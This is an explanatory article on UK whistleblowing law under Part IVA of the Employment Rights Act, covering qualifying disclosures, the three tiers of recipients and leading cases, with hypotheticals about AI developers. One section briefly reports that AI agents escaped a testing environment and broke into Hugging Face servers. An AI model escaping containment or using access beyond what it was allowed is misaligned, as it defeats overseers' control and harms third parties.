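# The three tiers of UK whistleblowing law and when going public is protected

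## How does UK law decide whom a whistleblower may tell?

In British employment law, whistleblowing means a worker passing on information about wrongdoing or danger in the belief that doing so serves the public interest. The rules for Great Britain are in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996 (ERA), which was added by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA). They give workers a legal claim against an employer who punishes them for a "protected disclosure".

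A disclosure must meet two requirements to be protected. It must be a "qualifying disclosure" under section 43B, which sets out what the information must concern and what the worker must believe about it. The worker must also make it to a recipient permitted by sections 43C to 43H and meet the conditions for that recipient. A cook who tells the kitchen manager that customers have eaten contaminated food may therefore be protected, while a cook who posts the same words on social media may not be. According to the House of Commons Library's *Whistleblowing and gagging clauses* (2023), a disclosure that fails the conditions may also breach the worker's duty of confidence to the employer.

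The content of a disclosure must qualify under the law before it matters whom the worker told. In 1999 Helen Bright, a consultant psychiatrist, told the *Evening Standard* that she objected to a nun wearing her habit while working with mentally ill patients. She later argued that the habit put the nun and the patients at risk. The employment tribunal (the first-level court for such claims) found that she had no reasonable belief that anyone was in danger, so she had made no qualifying disclosure, and her claim would have failed whomever she had told. The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), which hears appeals on points of law, agreed in *Bright v. Harrow & Hillingdon Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001).

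### What the information must be

A disclosure qualifies under section 43B if the worker discloses information and reasonably believes both that it tends to show a "relevant failure" and that the disclosure is in the public interest. The relevant failures are a criminal offence, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, sexual harassment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The *Employment Rights Act 2025* added sexual harassment from 6 April 2026; before then, a worker had to fit it under another category, such as health and safety. The failure may be past, present or likely, and may occur in Britain or abroad. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it, or if a legal adviser reveals what a client said in confidence while seeking advice.

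Most of the argument in the cases is about "reasonable belief". The tribunal must find what the worker actually believed, then decide whether that belief was reasonable. A reasonable belief can be wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), an employee disclosed what he took to be criminal incitement to religious hatred. The disclosure qualified even though no such offence existed at the time, because he could reasonably believe that it did.

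The leading authority is now *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), in which the Court of Appeal applied the same two tests to the public interest. The worker must have believed, when speaking, that the disclosure was in the public interest, and that belief must have been reasonable. Lord Justice Underhill added that reasonable people can differ on this, so a tribunal may form its own opinion but must not substitute it for the worker's. He also allowed the worker to rely on reasons that only came to mind later, but a worker who cannot give any credible reason for believing this at the time will have trouble persuading a tribunal that the belief existed.

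Tribunals still misapply the reasonable belief test. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), an accountant had told her firm that the man reviewing her work was a disqualified company director and did not belong to a professional body. The employment tribunal thought she was trying to discredit him. It held that the disclosure was not in the public interest and that nobody had proved an offence. On appeal, Lord Fairley, President of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, found that the tribunal had never decided what she believed and had relied on its own view instead of asking what someone in her position could reasonably believe. He sent her claim about mistreatment short of dismissal to a new panel. Her dismissal claim still failed because the tribunal had found, on good evidence, that the firm dismissed her over her performance and her inability to work with the reviewer.

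A whistleblower's belief can also stop being reasonable as more evidence emerges. In *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) considered the case of a senior insurance underwriter who suspected fraud in a claim of about $54 million for an underground blowout at an oil well off Vietnam. When he first told his managers in November 2019, he had seen only the oil company's slides. The employment tribunal accepted that his belief was reasonable then, and also when he sent an email in May 2020. By September, three drilling experts from two firms of loss adjusters had considered his points and disagreed with him. He was still convinced, but he was not a drilling engineer, and the tribunal held that he could no longer reasonably believe there was fraud. The EAT found no legal error. The tribunal's conclusion was a finding of fact and sets no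 rule for other cases. But its reasoning is relevant to anyone considering going to the press after an internal complaint, because a thorough answer from the employer may weaken the belief on which the next disclosure depends.

### Six sections and three tiers

A disclosure that qualifies under section 43B is protected only if it also meets the statute's conditions for the person who receives it. The table lists these conditions.

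| Tier | Section | Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43C | The employer, or another person responsible for the failure | None for the employer. For another person, the worker must reasonably believe that the failure relates solely or mainly to that person's conduct, or to something for which that person has legal responsibility |
| First | 43D | A legal adviser | The worker makes the disclosure in the course of obtaining legal advice |
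| First | 43E | A government minister, including a Scottish minister | A minister appointed the employer, or appointed any member of the body that is the employer, under legislation |
| Second | 43F | A prescribed person: a regulator or other recipient that the government has listed for stated subjects | The worker reasonably believes that the failure falls within the recipient's listed subjects, and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true |
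| Third | 43G | Anyone else, such as a journalist | The worker reasonably believes that the information and any allegation are substantially true; does not act for personal gain; meets one of three preconditions (fear of retaliation, fear of a cover-up where no prescribed person exists, or an earlier disclosure to the employer or a prescribed person); and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
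| Third | 43H | Anyone else, where the failure is exceptionally serious | As for section 43G, except that the exceptional seriousness of the failure replaces the preconditions |

Part IVA does not use the word "tier", but lawyers do, because the six sections on whom a worker may tell fall into three groups by how much the worker has to show. A worker in the first group does not have to defend a belief that the allegation is substantially true. A worker who goes to a regulator does, and one who goes to a newspaper must also satisfy a tribunal that going there was reasonable. *Submission to BIS Call for Evidence* (Vandekerckhove and James, 2013) sorts the tiers by how far the information travels. In the first tier it stays inside the organisation, and in the second it reaches an outside agent. The two ways of sorting mostly agree, except that lawyers and ministers are outsiders whom a worker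 can tell on first-tier terms. That makes some sense, as a lawyer has to keep the client's secret and the minister was involved in appointing the people who run the organisation.

The conditions for protection get stricter with each tier, but a worker need not go through the tiers in order. Section 43F, for instance, does not require the worker to try the employer first.

The government's guidance *Whistleblowing*, published in April 2026, sets out the same third-tier conditions for disclosures to "a media organisation" and for social media posts. It states that workers who make these disclosures are protected only in limited circumstances.

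### Why Parliament graded the recipients, and what changed in 2013

PIDA received royal assent on 2 July 1998 and came into force a year later. Richard Shepherd, the MP who introduced the bill, wanted it to be safe for employees to raise the alarm about threats to patients, public safety, public money or savings. He hoped, in words reprinted in the legal magazine *Counsel*, that organisations would deal "with the message not the messenger". Vandekerckhove and James described the tiered model as a balance between public disclosure of wrongdoing and an organisation's interest in protecting information it may legitimately keep private. The tiers do this by making it easiest to tell the people best placed to put things right. In *Chesterton*, Lord Justice Beatson similarly described the provisions as broadly seeking to encourage employees to tell their employers.

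The three-tier structure remains, but the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 changed two of its rules for disclosures made on or after 25 June 2013.

One change brought in the public interest test. PIDA had "public interest" in its title, but the original section 43B did not mention it. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), a man lost his job after complaining that he had to operate a machine without supervision. The EAT held that a breach of his own employment contract counted as a breach of a "legal obligation". Workers could then base a whistleblowing claim on almost any complaint about their own contracts, and ministers wanted to stop that without excluding contract disputes that affected the public interest.

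*Chesterton* concerned how broadly to read the new words. Mohamed Nurmohamed, who ran the Mayfair office of a London estate agent, told his superiors that false figures of between £2 million and £3 million in the internal accounts were depressing the commission of about 100 senior managers, himself included. The employer argued that a private interest stays private however many colleagues share it. The charity Public Concern at Work, an intervener in the appeal, argued that a disclosure is in the public interest as soon as it serves anyone besides the worker. The Court of Appeal rejected both positions. It held that the character of the interest is what matters, and that a tribunal may consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how important their interests are and how badly they suffer, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. Nurmohamed won because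 he had alleged deliberate misstatement on a large scale by a prominent business. The judges left open whether the number of people sharing an interest could ever be enough by itself, and told tribunals to be cautious about finding that it was.

The 2013 Act also removed the requirement of good faith, which had applied to every route except legal advice. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal had held that a worker whose predominant motive was something like personal antagonism did not act in good faith, and such a worker lost the whole claim. The Act instead let tribunals cut compensation by up to 25 per cent for a disclosure not made in good faith. Underhill could find no official explanation for the change. Someone with a grudge can now make a protected disclosure if they also reasonably believe it to be in the public interest, although third-tier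 disclosures still must not be made for personal gain.

In an older press case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal counted it against Bright that she had gone to the *Evening Standard* largely to protect her own reputation. Today that finding on good faith would at most reduce her award, but her claim would still fail because she had no reasonable belief in the danger.

### Who is a worker, and whose rulings bind

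Part IVA protects "workers", a wider class than employees. The term includes people who contract to do work personally for someone who is not their client or customer, and section 43K adds agency workers, various NHS contractors and people on work experience as part of their training. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Whistleblowing in the UK* (2023), also listed judges and members of limited liability partnerships. It said the European Union's whistleblowing directive goes further, covering self-employed contractors, volunteers, non-executive directors and job applicants. When a job ends, only an employee can claim unfair dismissal. Other workers have to claim for "detriment", the ERA's word for harmful treatment.

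Some people who have used the law complain that terms such as "worker", "reasonable belief" and "public interest" are vague or narrow and wrongly exclude people. Their complaints appear in Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the Department for Business and Trade. The researchers warned that their material leans towards bad experiences because workers whose employers quietly fixed the problem are hard to find. The study is therefore useful for identifying difficulties with the law but is poor evidence of how common they are.

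A claim starts in an employment tribunal, which hears the witnesses and decides the facts. Its rulings bind the parties but no other tribunal. Either side can appeal on a point of law to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), whose decisions employment tribunals must follow. Further appeals go to the Court of Appeal in England and Wales or the Court of Session in Scotland, and finally to the UK Supreme Court. Personnel Today noted that the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Chesterton* binds both employment tribunals and the EAT.

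An appeal court will not usually overturn a finding of fact that the evidence could support, as the dismissal part of *Bibescu* shows. Whether a particular worker acted reasonably in speaking to a newspaper is largely a question of fact. Many decisions about going public are therefore single tribunal rulings, useful as examples of how a panel weighed the facts before it.

None of this legislation extends to Northern Ireland, where employment law is devolved. Workers there rely on parallel rules that began with the Public Interest Disclosure (Northern Ireland) Order 1998. Northern Ireland's courts may find decisions on the ERA persuasive but do not have to follow them.

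## What protects a worker who tells the employer?

Under section 43C(1)(a) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker who makes a qualifying disclosure to the employer does not have to believe that the allegation is substantially true, meet a precondition, or persuade a tribunal that speaking up was reasonable. Personal gain is no bar either, so a worker who reports a fraud in the hope of a reward can still be protected. The Employment Appeal Tribunal noted in *Argence-Lafon* that the employer is the most common recipient of protected disclosures.

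A worker who tells the employer does not need to believe that the allegation is substantially true, which matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds no records of a safety test that the company had a legal duty to run. She may be far from sure that anyone skipped the test, but still reasonably believe that the gap tends to show a breach and that reporting it is in the public interest. That belief is enough for section 43B, so she can take her suspicion to her manager. If she told a regulator that the company had skipped the test, she would need a reasonable belief that this allegation was substantially true.

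Employment tribunals sometimes confuse the section 43B test for what qualifies with the tests in sections 43C and 43G for whom the worker told. In *Mrs R Kealy v Westfield Community Development Association* (2023), a tribunal had made this mistake, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal called its findings unsafe and sent every claim to a new panel. The mistake may lead a tribunal to hold a worker who told the employer to a condition that Parliament attached only to outside disclosures.

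### Which people count as the employer

Most employers are companies or public bodies, so in practice a worker has to tell a particular person. Section 43C doesn't list who that can be. The law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts wrote in *External investigation auditor was "employer" for whistleblowing purposes* (2025) that employers generally know a disclosure to senior staff, to human resources or during a grievance may count. It is less clear whether telling a colleague counts.

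The most useful Employment Appeal Tribunal decision on telling a colleague is *Douglas v Birmingham City Council* (2003). Miss Douglas was a classroom assistant and staff governor at a primary school. When a teacher left, the head proposed to divide the teacher's responsibilities among existing staff. Douglas wanted the school to advertise externally so that people from ethnic minorities could apply. She raised her concerns in confidence with Barbara Canning, a fellow governor, who advised her to bring a grievance and then told the head about the conversation that evening. Douglas then sent the chair of governors, Mr Aslam, what she called an official complaint.

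The EAT held that only the letter was a disclosure to the employer. Douglas had gone to Canning for advice and had said she would pursue the matter herself, so she had not spoken to Canning in the role of employer ("qua employer"). Neither Canning's seats on the governing body and its staffing committee nor her report to the head changed this. Aslam was different because he led the governing body. The city council had appointed and paid Douglas, but the EAT treated the governing body as her employer under the wider definition in section 43K.

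*Douglas* binds employment tribunals, but it concerned one private conversation between two governors. It did not settle whether a worker is protected when they tell colleagues openly on a system that managers also use.

### Telling someone else who is responsible

Section 43C(1)(b) lets a worker go to another person or organisation that the worker reasonably believes to be solely or mainly responsible for the failure. If a developer's employee discovers that the contractor running its data centre has switched off the fire alarms, she can tell the contractor. She can be wrong about who is responsible, as long as her belief is reasonable. But if she thinks her employer and the contractor are equally to blame, she may not meet the "solely or mainly" test, and she would do better to tell her employer.

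A colleague could be the other responsible person, but only if the failure mainly concerns the colleague's own conduct or legal responsibilities. The employment tribunal in *Douglas* rejected this route for Canning because the concerns Douglas raised with her involved neither. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said it would have accepted this route for the letter to Aslam if the governing body had not been the employer.

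### Outsiders whom the employer has authorised

Under section 43C(2), a worker who tells an outsider is treated as having told the employer if the disclosure follows "a procedure whose use by him is authorised by his employer". This could be a hotline that an outside firm runs on the employer's behalf. The worker then has protection on first-tier terms.

The leading decision on what counts as authorised is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mrs L Chase v Northern Housing Consortium (1) Mrs Tracey Harrison (2)* (2025). Chase, the consortium's procurement director, had alleged breaches of procurement law and possible misuse of public funds. In late 2020 the consortium appointed an external auditor to investigate, and during the investigation she told the auditor about further concerns. She resigned in March 2021 and brought a claim. The employment tribunal held that what she told the auditor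 did not count, because the auditor had "no responsibility" within the consortium.

The EAT found that to be an error of law. The law firm HSF Kramer explained that a test of responsibility within the organisation would exclude all third parties and leave section 43C(2) with no effect. The EAT also rejected the consortium's argument that it would have had to authorise the use of the auditor specifically for making new disclosures. MFMac pointed out that, under the consortium's reading, an employer could appoint an outside investigator, withhold the specific permission and so leave anything said to the investigator unprotected.

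Tribunals must now ask whether the employer set up a procedure that workers could be expected, expressly or by implication, to use for protected disclosures. In Chase, the auditor was investigating complaints that managers had ignored or played down misconduct. The EAT thought it "not only foreseeable but highly likely" that the claimant and other witnesses would raise new concerns.

Employment tribunals must apply that test, but each panel decides on the facts whether a given procedure meets it. According to HSF Kramer, the EAT would treat a barrister's inquiry in the same way, even if the barrister's instructions did not mention new disclosures, as long as the worker was using the process properly and the employer had suggested or required it. Chase's case involved no such inquiry, so tribunals do not have to follow that remark, but most probably would. Chase did not win outright. The employment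 tribunal had taken nine months to produce a judgment that the EAT said included "unreadable nonsense", and a different tribunal was to rehear the whole case.

### Lawyers and ministers

Section 43D, which covers what a worker discloses while obtaining legal advice, is the simplest of the routes. Douglas's talk with Canning shows that a worker who asks a colleague for advice in confidence may get no protection, even though asking a solicitor the same thing would be protected. The section covers only the conversation with the lawyer, so if the lawyer then passes the story to a newspaper on the client's instructions, that is a new disclosure and must meet the conditions for telling a newspaper.

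Section 43E covers disclosures to ministers, but only where a minister appointed the employer or one of its members under legislation. The worker may tell any minister, even one who had no part in the appointment. The section is aimed at public bodies. An engineer at an ordinary private AI company who writes to the technology secretary cannot rely on it, because shareholders and boards choose the people who run such companies.

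### Is telling colleagues telling the employer?

A claim against Google by a former AI research engineer at Google DeepMind raises the question that *Douglas* left open. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, published by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports him, gives the fullest account. Google supplies cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defence, and Foxglove says the engineer used internal forums, email and flyers to question the company's support for military forces in Gaza. He also helped to organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, asking Google to restore its ban on developing AI for weapons and surveillance. Human resources staff then called him to meetings, which left him with the strong impression that the company discouraged such messages. He distributed more flyers and posters, and Google dismissed him.

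Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates it to September. The engineer, who has not made his name public, is claiming unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and whistleblowing detriment. He argues that he was alerting colleagues and management that Google was failing to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that this account "does not accurately reflect the facts", and that the company would not dismiss an employee for sharing opinions or for constructive debate in line with its policies. No news of a hearing or ruling had appeared by early December 2026, so the statute and the appeal decisions are the only guide to how a tribunal might treat his messages.

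Anything the worker told human resources staff fits section 43C best. They deal with workers on the company's behalf, so if he gave them information about a breach, he very probably told his employer.

The forum posts and emails are less certain to be protected. If he emailed a senior manager as well as fellow engineers, he can say that he told the employer, whoever else received the email. That is harder to argue for a post addressed to staff in general. He could distinguish *Douglas* by arguing that an open forum is not confidential and that managers can read it. Google could reply that section 43C protects a disclosure made *to* the employer, and that a manager who happens to see a message meant for engineers is like the head teacher who heard about Douglas's conversation second-hand.

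He might also argue that the forum was an authorised procedure under section 43C(2). Under *Chase*, authorisation can be implied, which helps him, and Google's statement that staff may debate within its policies helps a little. But Chase's employer had appointed someone to look into wrongdoing, which is quite different from providing a forum where staff may discuss the company's business. If human resources staff had told him to stop, it would be harder still to call his later posts authorised. His argument looks weakest for the flyers and posters, which followed no procedure and which any colleague could pick up or read.

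*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes the experience of another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel. She asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. By her account, posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a policy against "aggressive language". She resigned in October 2026.

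A worker in a similar position who brought a claim could cite the deletions as proof that the posts had reached someone acting for the company, but the employer could also cite them to show that it had never authorised the channel for that purpose. Her request to the manager did go to the employer, but asking to discuss a subject is not the same as disclosing information about it.

If a tribunal decides that telling colleagues is not telling the employer, the message usually counts as a wider disclosure, and the worker has to meet conditions written for disclosures to journalists and the public. That is an odd result for an internal message, and a tribunal might well try hard to avoid it. Until an appeal court rules on the point, a worker can avoid the dispute by sending the same information to a manager.

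### How far an authorised evaluator can be told

AI developers now bring in outside organisations to test their models and investigate incidents, and their staff talk to those outsiders as part of the job. A dispute at OpenAI shows how that can go wrong. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By the start of October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

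Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, by his account, OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email, and that the company had given her that access for recruiting. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

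OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR. It has repeatedly denied punishing them for speaking out, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reported. None of these reports mentions a British tribunal claim or suggests that British law applied to the three.

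Suppose, though, that a developer in Great Britain brought in an evaluator on similar terms and assigned an employee to brief it about an incident. She would have a strong case under section 43C(2) for anything she told the evaluator about that incident, because the company had set up the process and told her to use it. Under *Chase*, she would not need express permission to raise new concerns during the process if the company could have expected staff to raise them.

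Her position would weaken as she moved away from what the company had arranged. The METR investigation was fairly narrow. According to METR's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the audit's terms and limited access to data.

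If the British employee told such an evaluator about signs of the same behaviour a month earlier, she could fairly compare herself to Chase, who also gave an investigator new information connected with the original complaint. She would not seem to be following any authorised procedure if she sent the evaluator files about an unrelated product from a private account after the investigation had ended.

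The hardest case arises when an employer expressly forbids staff to discuss certain subjects with the evaluator. *Chase* did not involve an express ban, but the EAT refused to let the consortium escape section 43C(2) merely by leaving new disclosures out of the auditor's role. An employee could argue that an express ban is a cruder way of doing the same thing. The employer would answer that nobody can follow an authorised procedure by doing what it prohibits. That answer seems stronger for a ban on sharing security details than for a ban on mentioning the failures under investigation.

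*Chase* may also be less helpful when an evaluator is there only to measure what a model can do. The auditor in *Chase* was investigating complaints of misconduct, so more complaints were to be expected. A company that hires a firm to run routine tests before a release has less reason to expect staff to report wrongdoing to the testers. Unless the arrangement invites such reports, the testers are outsiders, and an employee who confides in them needs the protection of a later tier.

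## What more must be shown when telling a regulator or an MP?

Under section 43F of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker who makes a qualifying disclosure to a prescribed person, such as a regulator or an MP, needs better grounds for its contents than section 43B alone requires. The worker does not have to tell the employer first, meet a precondition or persuade a tribunal that going outside was reasonable. Hoping to gain from the disclosure does not rule out protection.

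The recipient has to be on a list made by ministerial order, which names each recipient and describes the subjects it covers. Section 43F does not protect someone who writes to an unlisted body, even if they honestly believe it is an official regulator. But the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the relevant failure falls within a listed recipient's subjects. An employee who reports a faulty machine to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, can therefore still be protected if the fault turns out to be another regulator's responsibility.

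The worker must also reasonably believe that the information, and "any allegation" in it, are "substantially true". This requirement causes most of the difficulty, because few people who report wrongdoing are equally sure of everything they write, and the Act does not set out what happens when only part of a report is well founded.

### The doctor who believed the gist

The usual starting point is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011). Ihab Korashi, an obstetrician and gynaecologist in Wales, thought a consultant in his department, whom the judgment calls Mr A, was not competent. The hospital asked a retired consultant to review Mr A's treatment of six patients. He reported that Mr A had treated four correctly. The notes for a fifth were missing, and he left out the sixth because she was suing. The hospital told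 Korashi it would take no further action, and in January 2005 he reported the same six cases to the General Medical Council (GMC), the regulator for doctors. In May 2006 he went to the police and linked Mr A to four deaths.

The GMC was not a prescribed person at the time, so the tribunal judged that complaint under section 43G, which uses the same words about substantial truth. Korashi had not believed every allegation he made. His barrister argued that he only had to believe the gist, which was that Mr A was not properly qualified. The hospital's barrister gave the example of a "scattergun" disclosure containing one good allegation and nine bad ones. Neither side could find an earlier case on the point.

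The EAT preferred the hospital's argument. A worker who goes to an outsider must reasonably believe that both the information and each allegation in it are substantially true. The EAT drew this from the structure of the Act, under which a worker takes on more responsibility as the recipient gets further from the employer, who can usually act soonest. It also pointed out that nobody has to make an allegation, which is useful to a cautious worker. The engineer who can find no records of a safety test may tell a regulator that the records are missing, which she knows, and leave the regulator to find out whether anyone ran the test.

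Korashi lost because the employment tribunal found that he had not complained to the GMC in good faith, which the law then required. Parliament has since removed that requirement. The EAT acknowledged that its views on substantial truth were "not necessary for the decision", but lawyers still cite them.

*Korashi* is also the leading decision on how a worker's own expertise affects what it is reasonable to believe. The EAT gave the example of a healthy young man who dies on the operating table during treatment for a sports injury. A lay observer might reasonably think the death tends to show a breach of duty, but a surgeon who knows the risks of the operation might not. An expert's opinion deserves respect, but a tribunal will also expect the expert to look at the available material, including the records, before accusing anyone.

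This counted against Korashi over the police complaint. Mr A had not operated on three of the four patients who died, and the professor who reviewed the deaths thought Korashi had made his allegation without knowing what was in the hospital records. Even Korashi's barrister accepted that, for at least one of the four deaths, Korashi could not have believed gross negligence was the cause.

A researcher who runs safety tests at an AI developer is in much the same position as the surgeon. If she tells a regulator that a model failed a test, a tribunal should give more weight to her reading of the results than to a salesman's. But if she could have checked the full test logs and did not, she will find it harder to justify an accusation that the logs would have disproved.

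Asking a few questions inside the company may also help her, although section 43F does not require it. The tribunal in *Korashi* criticised the claimant for never contacting the retired consultant, who could have helped him test his concern. That criticism concerned good faith, but a tribunal could now make it when deciding whether a belief was reasonable.

### Why all 19 of Jackson's disclosures failed

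The EAT applied *Korashi* to section 43F itself in *Jackson v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* [2026] EAT 112. In January 2014, Peter Jackson, a detective chief inspector, sent three long reports to the Independent Police Complaints Commission, then the police watchdog. According to Solicitors Journal's *Jackson v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police*, he alleged a culture of "cronyism" in the force. He also alleged that colleagues' failures had allowed someone to sexually abuse a child and had contributed to murders by Dale Cregan. Jackson said the force had punished him for the reports and eventually driven him out.

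In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr PJ Jackson v The Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police*, Mr Jackson relied on 19 disclosures, all within the three reports, and about 31 detriments. The tribunal had set aside 70 days for the hearing, but it took 102, spread over 18 months from November 2021, with more than 10,000 pages of documents. The panel found that he had made no protected disclosures, so it did not decide whether the force had mistreated him because of them. It also found that the force had not forced him out. The EAT dismissed his appeal more than twelve years after he wrote to the watchdog.

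Solicitors Journal reported that his disclosures failed both the basic test in section 43B and the substantial truth test in section 43F. *Employment Law Digest September 2026* (Adams, 2026) describes them as failing one test or the other, which suggests that the reasons varied between disclosures. One of his central claims was that a "murderer" remained free to walk the streets of Manchester because a colleague had mishandled the investigation of a death. The tribunal found that he did not reasonably believe this, and the EAT held that the tribunal was entitled to reach that finding.

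The tribunal took his seniority into account in deciding what he could reasonably believe, according to Old Square Chambers, whose barrister Simon Gorton KC acted for the Chief Constable. His rank did not help him, because a detective chief inspector knows how the police investigate a death, much as the surgeon in *Korashi* knows the risks of an operation.

Adams also reported that the tribunal could consider the claimant's delay, and how he had raised matters through grievances, when deciding whether he held the necessary beliefs. This is awkward for workers because employers often tell them to use the grievance procedure. However, the EAT said only that such conduct may be relevant. A worker who waited a long time before going to a regulator would be wise to have an explanation.

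### Why a worker cannot fillet a report

On appeal, Jackson mainly argued that the tribunal should have tested only the passages of his reports that his lawyers had quoted in the list of issues agreed by both sides. The Chief Constable replied that Jackson could not "fillet" his own disclosures. The EAT agreed, because a worker who could cut out the passages he did not reasonably believe would escape the stricter test for outside disclosures. It saw no unfairness to Jackson, because the Chief Constable's lawyers had questioned him on the wider material during the hearing.

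A tribunal may test a whistleblower's belief only in the parts of a report connected to the disclosures he relies on. As Chowdhury explained in *Whistleblowers and reports to regulators*, Jackson did not have to believe everything in all three reports. If one of them had included a false but unrelated complaint about parking, that should not have affected what he wrote about a murder investigation.

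He also complained that the tribunal had in effect required him to believe that 95 per cent of the material was true. The EAT rejected this too. The test is qualitative, so a tribunal has to consider what the doubtful parts allege and how much they matter. A report containing nineteen accurate statements about shift patterns and one baseless accusation of murder would not be substantially true just because 95 per cent of its statements were accurate.

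Lawyers who have summarised the judgment do not all describe the test in the same way. Chowdhury wrote that the worker must reasonably believe that every allegation is substantially true, and that believing the general gist is not enough. Adams agreed that believing the gist is not enough, but also wrote that Jackson lacked the necessary belief in "important allegations". Gabrielle Scriven of the law firm Backhouse Jones, in a note also called *Whistleblowing*, described the test as whether Jackson believed the "substance" of the information and allegations to be substantially true.

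The difference would matter to a worker whose otherwise sound report includes one minor accusation she cannot support. She could lose protection under the wording of *Korashi*, whereas a qualitative test seems to let the tribunal overlook the accusation. Chowdhury's version is closer to the statute, which refers to "any allegation", but Jackson lost on allegations that were far from minor. The EAT therefore probably did not need to decide what happens to a trivial one, and it is safer for a worker to assume that each allegation counts.

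Employment tribunals must now follow *Jackson* on the main points: belief in the gist is not enough, and a worker cannot avoid the test by quoting selectively. The findings about what Jackson himself believed do not bind tribunals in other cases. On the last day of the appeal hearing, Jackson's side tried to add a point about the proper scope of the inquiry under section 43F, and the EAT refused because it was too late. The EAT thought the point would have made little practical difference to him, but another claimant may raise it early enough.

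### One good finding and one overstated accusation

Suppose a data engineer at a British AI developer discovers that the company has trained a model on customers' private medical messages. She has the logs and the privacy notice in which the company promised not to do this. She reports it to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, and adds that the chief executive ordered the training and is now destroying the evidence. Her only evidence for the claims about the chief executive is that someone deleted a chat channel a week after she asked about the data.

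The first paragraph on its own would very likely be a protected disclosure. The Commissioner is a prescribed person, data protection is within the Commissioner's remit, and the engineer has good reason to think her information is true. The second paragraph puts that protection at risk. Both paragraphs are about the same training data, so a tribunal following *Jackson* would probably read them together. She cannot show that she reasonably believed the accusation in the second, and it is much too serious to count as a minor error. If her only mistake had been writing 40,000 messages instead of 38,000, her letter would still have been substantially true.

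She could have protected herself by writing that someone deleted the channel on a certain date, and that she did not know who or why. That would have given the Commissioner the same lead without making an accusation she had to defend. If she had sent her original letter to her manager, the substantial truth test would not have applied, and the evidence about the medical messages could have been enough to protect her under section 43C.

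### Who on the list could hear an AI concern?

The list is in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*. The original version has no specific entry for AI safety. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, did not exist then, so a disclosure to it can come under section 43F only if a later amendment has added it. Ministers have changed the list several times, so a worker should check the current version before writing to anyone. The table shows the 2014 entries closest to the concerns of someone at an AI developer.

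| Recipient | Subjects listed in 2014 | A concern that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection and freedom of information law | Training a model on personal data unlawfully |
| Health and Safety Executive | The health or safety of people at work, and of the public where the danger comes from people's work, except at certain nuclear and defence sites | A dangerous data centre, and arguably a dangerous model |
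| Local authorities that enforce health and safety law | The health or safety of people at work, and of the public where the danger comes from people's work | Unsafe conditions in an office |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Competition in UK markets, and goods or services sold in ways that harm consumers | A deal that shuts out rival developers, or false claims about a product |
| The business secretary | Company fraud, other misconduct involving companies, and consumer safety | A product that the company knows will harm its users |
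| Director of the Serious Fraud Office | Serious or complex fraud | Faked test results used to win investors |
| Children's Commissioner | The rights, welfare and interests of children | A chatbot that encourages children to hurt themselves |
| Office of Communications (Ofcom) | Communications networks, broadcasting, media ownership, and competition in communications markets | A failure in a communications network |
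| A member of the House of Commons | Any subject listed for anyone else | Any of the above |

Ofcom's entry doesn't mention online safety because its wording dates from 2014, and Parliament gave Ofcom that work only in the Online Safety Act 2023. A worker who wants to tell Ofcom that a platform is breaking the Act needs an amended entry that covers online safety. Otherwise, the worker would have to argue that it was reasonable to think the 2014 wording covered it, which would be difficult for anyone whose job involves the Act.

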